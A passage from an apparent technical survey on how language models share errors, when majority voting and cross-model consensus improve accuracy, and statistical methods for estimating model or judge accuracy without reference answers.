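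All these probabilities depend on how the models' errors are related. But however they are related, two conflicting answers can't both be right if the question has only one right answer, as with repeated samples from one model. Two models that disagree on 32 of 100 such questions have made at least 32 errors between them, and a tester can establish this without reference answers. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and both may be wrong if there are more than two options. Matching answers can both be right or both be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the models are right or that they are wrong.

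## How often models share errors, and when consensus still helps

An answer that models agree on is less trustworthy if they often agree on false ones. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving many models questions with known answers. Most of their results are evidence against relying on consensus, but some tests found large gains from it.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim and colleagues made the largest count of shared errors, using stored answers from two public leaderboards. The first, Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The second leaderboard, run by the company HuggingFace, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Models that were both wrong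 chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

However, tempting wrong options and faulty reference answers would also push the figure above the third expected from random choice, so the 60% doesn't measure how much of the matching comes from the way developers train their models.

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how each characteristic of a pair of models affected its match rate, holding the others fixed. On HuggingFace, having the same developer raised the match rate by 6.6 points, and having the same underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy matched on about 60% of their joint errors, compared with about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate. This may be because accurate models have few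 errors left, and these tend to fall on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty reference.

*HalluScore* (2026), a test of hallucination in question answering, seems to suggest the opposite. The questions on which GPT-5 hallucinated often overlapped by less than 35% with those of other models, while two large Qwen models overlapped by 69.8%. But a model that seldom hallucinates can have a low overlap simply because it has few such questions. The match rate on Helm avoids this problem because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

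Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. So if a model becomes better than its judge, its score will not reflect all of the improvement.

### Nine judges and 125 votes

The nine judges that Kohli found to be worth 2.18 independent votes each read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already given their verdicts, and the majority verdict served as the reference answer.

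The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. To estimate what independent judges would have scored, Kohli measured each judge's pattern of errors at three levels of difficulty, then simulated votes with the same patterns but with each judge erring independently. The simulated panel scored about 94%.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of these verdicts were right. The other 29 were shared errors, and fewer than one would be expected if the judges had erred independently. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same verdict. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right on only 63.1% of pairs, so unanimity was still some evidence that a verdict was right.

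Ambiguous pairs may account for some of these errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and only 179 of the 1,000 got the same verdict from at least 80 of the 100 people. If people split 52 to 48 and all nine judges side with the 48, their verdicts count as nine errors, although many careful readers would agree with the judges.

Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, however. On the 179 clearer pairs, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. There the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, and it scored 92.7%, compared with the 99.5% predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

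Changing how the judges voted didn't help either. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the score on the sentence pairs from 72.0% to 72.2%. Telling the judges to reason step by step lowered the score to 69.2% and made their errors more alike.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models yes-or-no questions about general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 answers per question from each model, giving 125 votes, and combined the votes in five ways. None consistently beat a single answer. On 100 factual questions, taking the majority of a model's own 25 answers raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but changed the accuracy of each of the other four models by at most about two percentage points.

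These question sets are small. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score is roughly eight points either way, and the expert set has only 35. The study is good evidence that voting brings no large, dependable gain on such questions, but it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

### Questions that defeat every model

A vote can't produce the right answer if no model gives it. If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, any method that picks one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured β, the co-failure rate, for up to 67 models from 21 providers.

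| Task | Questions | All models wrong | Best single model | Upper limit for any choice among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answers) | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (options removed) | 79 | 12.7% | 77% | 87.3% |

The last two rows show the effect of answer format. Chen took 79 of the science questions, each of which at least one model had answered correctly in multiple-choice form, and asked them again without the options. This time, ten of the questions got no correct answer from any model, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

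Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would miss is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. A co-failure rate of zero on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't mean that any model knew the answers. Grading may explain another part. Five model judges graded the free responses, and an option list can show what form the answer should take, such as which unit to use.

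The rate for MATH-500 is probably too high. Liu had one model, Qwen3-235B, attempt all 500 problems twelve times each, and it answered all but seven (98.6%) correctly at least once. So Qwen3-235B solved at least ten of the 17 problems on which Chen marked all 67 models wrong, under Liu's grading, which accepts equivalent mathematical expressions. Chen's grader matched final answers and may have rejected some right ones written in an unexpected form. The programming result avoids this problem because Chen ran the programs against tests.

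Chen also estimated the co-failure rate from the correlations between pairs of models. For MATH-500 the estimate was 2.1%, well below the measured 5.2%, and the gap grew with the number of models. Chen attributes the gap to a few questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose all models fail on the same 3% of questions, and each independently gets 15% of the rest wrong. Two models are then both wrong on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.15², or 5.2%, of questions. Ten models are all wrong on 3.0%, and adding more models can't lower that. Incorrect reference answers would produce the same pattern.

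All 15 models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* missed the same five of its 305 multiple-choice questions. The paper classes one as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine, while a third depended on a document that the models hadn't received. On the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more specific option. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

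### Where consensus raised accuracy

The strongest results in favour of consensus come from Liu, who used it to choose among one model's answers. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions. Liu then picked the Qwen solution whose final answer matched the most other models, and compared it with Qwen's most frequent answer.

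| Questions | Number | Qwen's most frequent answer right | Consensus choice right | Right answer among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
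| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, consensus raised the number of right answers from 11 to 17 out of 30. It found the right answer whenever Qwen had produced one, so all six changes were improvements. If the two methods were equally good, all six changes would favor consensus about one time in 64. The OlympiadBench result is more reliable because it is based on nearly 50 additional right answers.

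The gain on the science questions in GPQA was only five answers, which could easily be chance. But when Liu repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the solutions, consensus gained 6.6 points on GPQA, which is unlikely to be chance, and another 20 points on AIME 2024.

Some of the first AIME gain came from adding better models. DeepSeek's most frequent answer was right on 63.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56.7% when consensus was used to choose among Qwen's solutions. A vote by all four models, not restricted to Qwen's solutions, scored 70.0%. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to about 77%, while removing either Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%.

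To separate the effect of variety from that of ability, Liu compared votes by different models with repeated votes by one model, averaging over all four models so that individual accuracy was the same on both sides. Using different models added between 12.5 and 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. Variety can evidently help a great deal, but the benefit varied widely even between two years of the same competition.

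Variety alone usually brings small gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels chosen for variety with equally capable panels on ten benchmarks. The varied panels gave 0.9 more right answers and 0.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro. They gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right ones on nine.

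### A law for consensus and its shared-error floor

Liu also derived a formula for how often a panel will be right, and how often it will agree unanimously on something false. The formula uses the number of models M and three measurements:

- a, the models' average accuracy
- ρ, the average correlation between their errors
- s, the probability that a model that is wrong gives the common wrong answer, the attractor

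Each question has its own probability that a model will answer correctly. Liu assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with average a and a spread that produces the correlation ρ. Given that probability, the models answer independently. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all M models are wrong is

P(all wrong) = [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

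The shared-error floor is this probability multiplied by sᴹ, the probability that all M wrong answers are the attractor.

Four models with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5 (so k = 1) have a (0.2/1) × (1.2/2) × (2.2/3) × (3.2/4), or about 7.0%, chance of all being wrong. If a wrong model gives the attractor 90% of the time (s = 0.9), the floor is 7.0% × 0.9⁴, or 4.6%. If it does so half the time, the floor is only 0.4%. With independent errors and s = 0.9, the floor would be 0.1%. Correlation and a strong attractor together raise the floor far more than either does alone.

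*Unanimously Bullish* uses the same distribution to study share-trading calls from three models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the errors had been independent.

The next table gives the results for Liu's four models when each answered the questions directly.

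| Questions | All four agree | Right when all four agree | Measured floor | Predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

Unanimous answers can be unreliable even when the floor is low. On GPQA the floor is six questions, or 3.0% of the total. But the models agreed on only 26 questions, so nearly a quarter of their unanimous answers were marked wrong.

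Liu examined these six answers and found that two were right but worded differently from the reference. In a third, all four models gave a heat of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Liu describes these as the same quantity in different units, so the agreement may reflect a shared habit of using a certain unit more than a shared false belief. A fourth case looks like a real error. All four models made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

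The figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may also depend on how the questions were asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Liu's four models, scored 85.0% on MMLU-Pro questions in Chen's study, but Liu's panel scored only 45.8%. Liu's description of the GPQA errors suggests that the models wrote free-text answers, so they may not have seen the options. Whatever caused the gap, the 14.3% floor is probably not a good estimate of how often these models share a false belief about general knowledge.

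With a single attractor, the formula predicted a floor of 41% for MMLU-Pro, so Liu replaced s with the measured shares of several common wrong answers, which lowered the prediction to 15.5%. On the two AIME sets, the formula overestimated the panel's accuracy by about 6 and 10 points. One likely reason is that it counts ties as correct, while a real panel has no way to pick the correct answer from a tie.

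The formula also implies that the floor will approach zero as a panel grows. Even if s is 90%, the chance that 67 wrong models all give the attractor is below 0.1%. But the floor will stop falling if a few questions have a wrong answer that practically every model gives, as Chen's explanation of co-failure would allow. Liu tested panels of at most six models, too few to show which happens.

Using the formula still requires some reference answers. A panel can vote without them, but a tester needs them to measure accuracy, error correlation and the share of wrong answers that match. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions from the same field are enough.

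### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can also help to find errors without joining a vote. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and then measure how probable a second model considers each piece of that answer, usually a word or part of a word. If the second model gives the pieces probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

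exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

For a single-token answer, the score is 1 divided by the probability. In one example, a Llama model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, when the right year is 1941. If a Qwen model assigns "1942" a probability of 1%, the score is 100; at 50%, it would be 2. A high score is a reason to check the answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this method had a 0.73 chance of ranking a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better than the second model's score.

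Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers match takes more compute but works better. This method scored 0.76 on MMLU, 0.78 on trivia with supporting texts, 0.79 on trivia without them, and 0.90 on school mathematics. In these comparisons, the second model was at least five points more accurate than the first, which probably helped.

The warning fails when both models make the same mistake. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's trivia answers, the probability method scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored about 0.85. All the models in this study are small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

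Disagreement can also show where more computation is worthwhile. Liu ran two models first and used the other two only when the first pair disagreed. The first pair disagreed on 11% of MATH-500 problems, and accuracy was the same as when all four models answered every problem. On AIME 2024, the first pair disagreed on 60% of problems.

Although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report negative results on voting, the conference version of their paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement could still serve as a warning sign that a question needs evidence, tools or a human check.

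### Open answers and multiple choice

The studies differ in answer format, which affects how often models share errors. When models choose from a list of options, lucky guesses make it less likely that they all get a question wrong, but their wrong answers should match more often because there are fewer ways to be wrong. Without options, all the models should fail on more questions, but an answer that several of them share should be more trustworthy.

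Chen's experiment supports the first prediction but doesn't test the second, because it counts questions that every model got wrong, whether or not their answers matched. Liu's sets differ in subject as well as format, and the format of two of them is uncertain. A clean test would use the same questions with and without options and compare the wrong answers.

Models can make the same error even when answers are open-ended. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to nonexistent items in code written in the programming language Rust. More than one model had invented the same item in 55% of cases involving modules (named units of code) and 25% of other cases. Invented module names often follow the usual naming pattern, which may be why several models produce the same one.

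Models can also share errors when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, with an error correlation of about 0.65. In three of four comparisons, averaging the estimates of 14 or 15 models hardly reduced their bias, which would have shrunk almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent. The study flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference.

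### Reasoning and recall

Liu's biggest gains were in mathematics. A model can make an error at many points in a long calculation, and different errors usually lead to different numbers. Factual errors are more likely to come from a common source, such as a popular misconception. This would explain why voting works better for calculation than for recall.

Language models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems and looked at the problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. On MATH, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. On the AIME competition problems, it made up 20% to 63%. When several models missed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

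Chen's results also weaken the distinction. On one question set, a panel of three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance. Reasoning also didn't make Kohli's judges more independent.

Whether consensus helps seems to depend more on how widely wrong answers scatter than on whether the task involves reasoning. This is still discouraging for factual accuracy, because most factual benchmarks test recall. A 20-point gain from consensus on competition mathematics is poor evidence that it will help as much with dates, legal rules or drug doses.

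### The average member or the best one

Some of the disagreement comes from whether a vote is compared with the panel's average member or its best. Kohli's panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average judge, and the Colombian law panel was nearly 10 points more accurate than its average model. Voting looks much worse when compared with the best member. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, also found that a vote of twelve models was no better than the best of them.

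| Test | Models | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| *From Small to Large* | 12 | 88.3% | 88.0% |

Shared errors are only one reason for this, because weaker models can also outvote a stronger one that is right. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's vote was less accurate than its best member, by 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier one.

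Choosing the panel's members carefully can help a little. On the medical questions, the best possible panel had four models and scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best single model, at about three times the cost. But finding that panel required the reference answers, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

Finding the best model in a panel requires reference answers too. Choosing it after seeing the results also slightly overstates its accuracy, because some of its lead may be luck. Liu accepts that voting doesn't beat the best member of a very unequal panel, but argues that people often don't know which member that is. This is a fair defence of voting when nobody has tested the models on similar questions. If earlier tests have identified a clearly better model, using it alone is usually cheaper and at least as accurate.

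### Questions chosen because models fail

Benchmark makers often remove questions that current models can answer. This keeps a test difficult, but it also makes voting look worse than it would on ordinary questions.

The invented test from the discussion of Condorcet's theorem shows how strong this effect can be. It had 80 ordinary questions, on which each model is right 95% of the time, and 20 misleading ones, on which each is right 20% of the time. If the test's maker keeps only the questions that one model gets wrong, 4 ordinary questions and 16 misleading ones remain on average. A new model's accuracy falls from 80% on the full test to 35% on the filtered one, and the accuracy of a nine-model majority falls from about 80% to 22%. Voting made almost no difference on the full test, but it lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the filtered one, although the models haven't changed.

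The yes-or-no questions that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took from Humanity's Last Exam had gone through such a filter, so the results on them are weak evidence about voting on ordinary questions. Their other question sets hadn't been filtered this way, so the lack of a consistent gain on those sets is more informative. Filtering can't explain the Colombian result either, since its questions came from law students and legal staff, and experts reviewed them for quality.

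Humanity's Last Exam was also the exception among the ten benchmarks used to compare varied panels with equally capable ones. Per 100 questions, the varied panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers there, the largest reduction on any benchmark, but they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. On questions this misleading, variety helped mainly by preventing majorities for wrong answers, and it seldom produced a majority for the right answer instead.

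## What unlabelled answers alone can and cannot reveal about accuracy

To weight a vote or pick the best model in a panel, a tester has to know how accurate each model is, which normally takes reference answers. Statistical methods can estimate accuracy from the answers alone if the raters (the people or models judging the claims) make unrelated errors. If some raters share errors, these methods usually overestimate those raters' accuracy.

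### Estimating the truth and the raters together

Doctors may record different answers in the same patient's medical records, and often nobody knows which answer is true. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate each doctor's error rate without knowing the true answers.

Applied to true-or-false claims, the method starts from a rough guess about which claims are true, such as the majority verdict. It then repeats two steps:

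1. Treat the current guess as the truth and estimate each rater's sensitivity (the share of true claims that the rater accepts) and specificity (the share of false claims that the rater rejects).
2. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each claim is to be true, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.

The guess is a probability, not a verdict. If T is the current probability that a claim is true, the formulas in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) lead to this estimate for the first step:

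sensitivity = (sum of T over the claims the rater accepted) / (sum of T over all claims)

Specificity works the same way, with 1 − T in place of T and rejected claims in place of accepted ones. The average of T over all claims is the estimated share of true claims.

For the second step, suppose half of all claims are true, rater A is right 90% of the time, and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. A accepts a claim that B and C reject. If the claim is true, this pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The claim is therefore true with probability 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although the majority rejected it.

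The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene call slow but sure. It is guaranteed only to reach a solution that no small change would improve, as Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*. A very different set of accuracies might fit the answers better, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

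### Three raters and three agreement rates

Answers can reveal accuracy without any outside information. The reason is easiest to see with three yes-or-no raters, a case that *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) solves directly, without iteration.

Let each rater's accuracy p be rescaled to a = 2p − 1, so that a perfect rater has a = 1 and a coin flip has a = 0. Rescale the rate g at which two raters agree in the same way, to c = 2g − 1. If the errors of raters X, Y and Z are independent, each pair's rescaled agreement is the product of the two rescaled accuracies:

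a(X) × a(Y) = c(XY)

a(X) × a(Z) = c(XZ)

a(Y) × a(Z) = c(YZ)

The tester can observe everything on the right. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only X:

a(X)² = c(XY) × c(XZ) / c(YZ)

Suppose X and Y agree on 74% of claims, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%. The rescaled rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a(X)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. That makes a(X) 0.8 and X's accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Y and 70% for Z. Two raters would not be enough, because they provide only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies.

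This version works only if each rater is about equally accurate on true and false claims. Jaffe and colleagues drop that requirement and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity separately, using how often each rater says yes and how three raters' answers vary together.

Both versions leave two possible solutions, because the formula gives the square of a(X), which has two roots. Raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, note the same symmetry in their own method, where reversing every true answer and every error rate fits the data equally well. The usual remedy is to assume that most raters do better than chance. That assumption would make inaccurate models look accurate on a set of misleading questions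 that most models get wrong.

Logical constraints can sometimes break the symmetry, because they add information that the raters' agreement doesn't contain. Platanios and colleagues, for example, use rules such as "nothing can be both a city and an animal".

### What shared errors do to the estimates

The next table applies the three-rater formula to invented raters. In the second, third and fifth rows, Y and Z share errors while X errs independently. In the fourth row, all three share errors.

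| Error correlation | True accuracy of X, Y, Z | Agreement XY, XZ, YZ | Estimated accuracy of X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 80%, 80% | 68%, 68%, 68% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Y and Z: 0.5 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 68%, 68%, 84% | 72%, 91%, 91% |
| Y and Z: 1 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 68%, 68%, 100% | 68%, 100%, 100% |
| All pairs: 0.5 | 80%, 80%, 80% | 84%, 84%, 84% | 91%, 91%, 91% |
| Y and Z: 0.8 | 90%, 70%, 70% | 66%, 66%, 92% | 68%, 96%, 96% |

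The formula assumes that all agreement comes from accuracy, so each error that Y and Z share but X doesn't make raises their estimated accuracy and lowers X's. In the last row, X is the most accurate rater by 20 points, but the formula estimates that it is the least accurate by 28 points.

If three models began to share errors after the first test (the change from the first row to the fourth), a tester using this method would report on the next test that accuracy had risen from 80% to 91%, even though none of the models had improved.

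The formula sometimes gives an impossible result, which shows that the errors were not independent. For example, if X agrees with Y on 90% of claims and with Z on 90%, but Y and Z agree on only 80%, the formula gives X an accuracy of about 102%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses such failures to reject groups of raters whose errors are too closely related. The remaining groups sometimes gave estimates within about 1% of the truth, but even small correlations are still hard to handle, according to the paper.

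A simpler method treats the majority verdict as the truth and scores each rater against it. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that this method never gives an impossible result, however wrong it is, so its output can't reveal that it is wrong. The three-rater formula can also be wrong without any visible sign, since every estimate in the table above looks plausible.

A fourth rater helps in some cases. Suppose the second row also had a rater W, who is 80% accurate and independent of the others. Y's estimated accuracy would be 80% from the trio W, X and Y but 91% from X, Y and Z, so at least one estimate must be wrong. But if all four raters share errors equally, every trio gives 91% and the error goes undetected.

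Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. Two tests may measure the same substance in the blood and so fail on the same patients. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, add that researchers often can't tell whether such a dependence exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested models for cases where the pattern of dependence is unknown.

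### Newer methods for panels of language models

Because language models' errors correlate strongly, Dawid and Skene's method should help little when the raters are models. Kohli tested it on the nine judges whose combined votes were worth about two independent ones. It was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs from MNLI, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On three other sets of questions, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

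*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) replaces the assumption that judges are independent with a model in which each pair of judges can tend to vote together. It gives an example with three judges where a method that assumes independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses each judge's exact accuracy.

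Another of their examples shows that votes together can hold information that no single judge's record contains. Each judge accepts half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so is useless individually. But the judges nearly all vote the same way on true claims, whether yes or no, and split evenly on false ones. A method that assumes the judges' errors are independent extracts no information from these votes, while one that looks only at how lopsided each vote is would classify nearly every claim correctly, given enough judges. The example is artificial, but it shows that the right way to interpret agreement depends on how the judges' errors are related.

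Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the older methods on three real tasks (judging relevance, toxicity and summaries) with six judge models, but their method still has to assume a particular form of dependence. *AGORA* (2026) addresses a separate weakness: Dawid and Skene's method sorts items into a few classes, while judges often rate quality on a scale. It proves that if quality varies continuously, this mismatch causes a loss of accuracy that adding more items cannot remove.

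### Why the answers fit any share of true claims

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) consider a panel of models that accept or reject claims, and ask what share of the claims is true. If the claims all come from one model's answers, that share is the model's accuracy. They prove that without any assumption about how the panel's errors depend on one another, its responses are compatible with every share from 0 to 1.

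The responses alone cannot rule out any share of true claims. Each claim gets a pattern of responses, such as "accept, accept, reject". Without labels, the tester cannot rule out that every pattern occurs at the same rate among true claims as among false ones. In that case, the responses are unrelated to the truth, and the tester would see the same pattern frequencies whether 5% or 95% of the claims were true.

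In symbols, let θ be the share of true claims, and let q₁ and q₀ be the frequencies of a pattern among true and false claims. The tester sees only the mixture

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)q₀

If q₁ and q₀ both equal p, this equation holds for every θ. θ is therefore not identified, which means that the data and the assumptions don't determine a single value for it.

Asking more questions doesn't help. Chen and colleagues show that if a method always reports an interval, and that interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time in all such cases, the method must report the entire range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. Assuming that true claims get at least as many acceptances as false ones doesn't help either, because the two numbers could still be equal.

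Nobody thinks language models' answers are unrelated to the truth, and the theorem doesn't suggest that they are. But to get from a panel's responses to an accuracy of 80%, a tester has to specify how strongly the responses are related to the truth, and can't determine that from the responses alone.

Comparing two models' unlabelled answers shows how far apart their accuracies can be, because only the questions they answer differently can contribute to the gap. If a new version of a model gives the same answer as the old one to 95% of a set of questions, its accuracy on that set can't have changed by more than 5 percentage points. A tester could therefore reject a claimed gain of 8 points on those questions without any reference answers.

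### Bounds from outside calibration

The situation improves once somebody has checked the panel against the truth. Suppose that outside evidence shows a judge's sensitivity to be at least a and its specificity to be at least b. (How to collect such evidence is the subject of a later section.) If the judge accepts a share w of the claims, Chen and colleagues show that the true share θ satisfies

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

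with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at that limit.

The judge accepts at least a fraction a of the true claims, so w is at least aθ, which gives the upper bound w/a on θ. It accepts at most a fraction 1 − b of the false claims, so even if it accepts every true claim, w is at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Solving for θ gives the lower bound.

If a judge has a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 70%, and it accepts 80% of a model's claims, the model's accuracy is between 0.50/0.70, or about 71%, and 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. These are the tightest limits possible with this information. If the tester knew that sensitivity and specificity were exactly 95% and 70%, they could calculate the accuracy exactly, as 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

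The bounds are not useful if the judge is bad enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct, so the model scores 100% whatever its true accuracy. Such a judge has a specificity of zero, which leaves no lower bound.

Now suppose the judge accepts 84% of the claims from a new version of the model. The bounds become 77% and 88%, which overlap the old ones, so a rise of four points in the accepted share doesn't prove that accuracy rose. The calibration may also no longer hold. If the new model shares more of the judge's errors, the judge will accept more of its false claims, as Kim and colleagues found. With accuracy fixed at 77% and sensitivity at 95%, a fall in specificity from 70% to about 53% would produce the whole rise.

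Chen and colleagues tried the bounds on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic (65.0%) or not toxic. Three models from 2023 also labelled the responses, and the paper compares what a tester could conclude from different records of the models' votes.

| Record used | Bounds on the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Claude-2's verdicts | 16% to 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts | 39% to 73% |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 50% to 71% |
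| All three, with each model's verdicts stored separately | 50% to 71% |
| Number of "toxic" votes only | 35% to 73% |

Adding two weaker models to GPT-4 didn't narrow the range. Storing only the number of votes nearly doubled the range's width, because two votes from the better models then look the same as two votes that include the worst model's. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured sensitivities and specificities widened the best range to between 47% and 74%.

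Even when all three models agreed, they were sometimes wrong. They unanimously flagged 4.3% of the harmless responses as toxic and passed 14.2% of the toxic ones. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only vote counts were available, and the bounds ran from 55% to 100%.

### Errors common to every judge

Judges often give scores instead of verdicts. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a parallel result for this case in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They treat each judge's score as the true quality of the answer plus an error, after removing any constant offset, and show that the scores alone can't reveal the part of the error that all judges share.

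The argument resembles the previous proof. For any set of scores, raising the assumed quality of some answers by any amount and lowering every judge's error on them by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. If three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, its quality may be about 8, or it may be 5, with every judge scoring it about 3 points too high.

Disagreement among judges measures only their individual errors, so it can be a poor guide to how wrong their average is, and a tester who prefers the panel with less disagreement may choose the worse one. Suppose five judges typically have a shared error of 3 points and individual errors of 1 point. Their scores will usually be within about a point of their average, but the average will be off by about 3 points. If the judges instead have no shared error and individual errors of typically 3 points, their scores will be spread about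 three times as widely, but the average will be off by only about 1.3 points.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the common error takes an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about how the errors arise.

### Peer prediction

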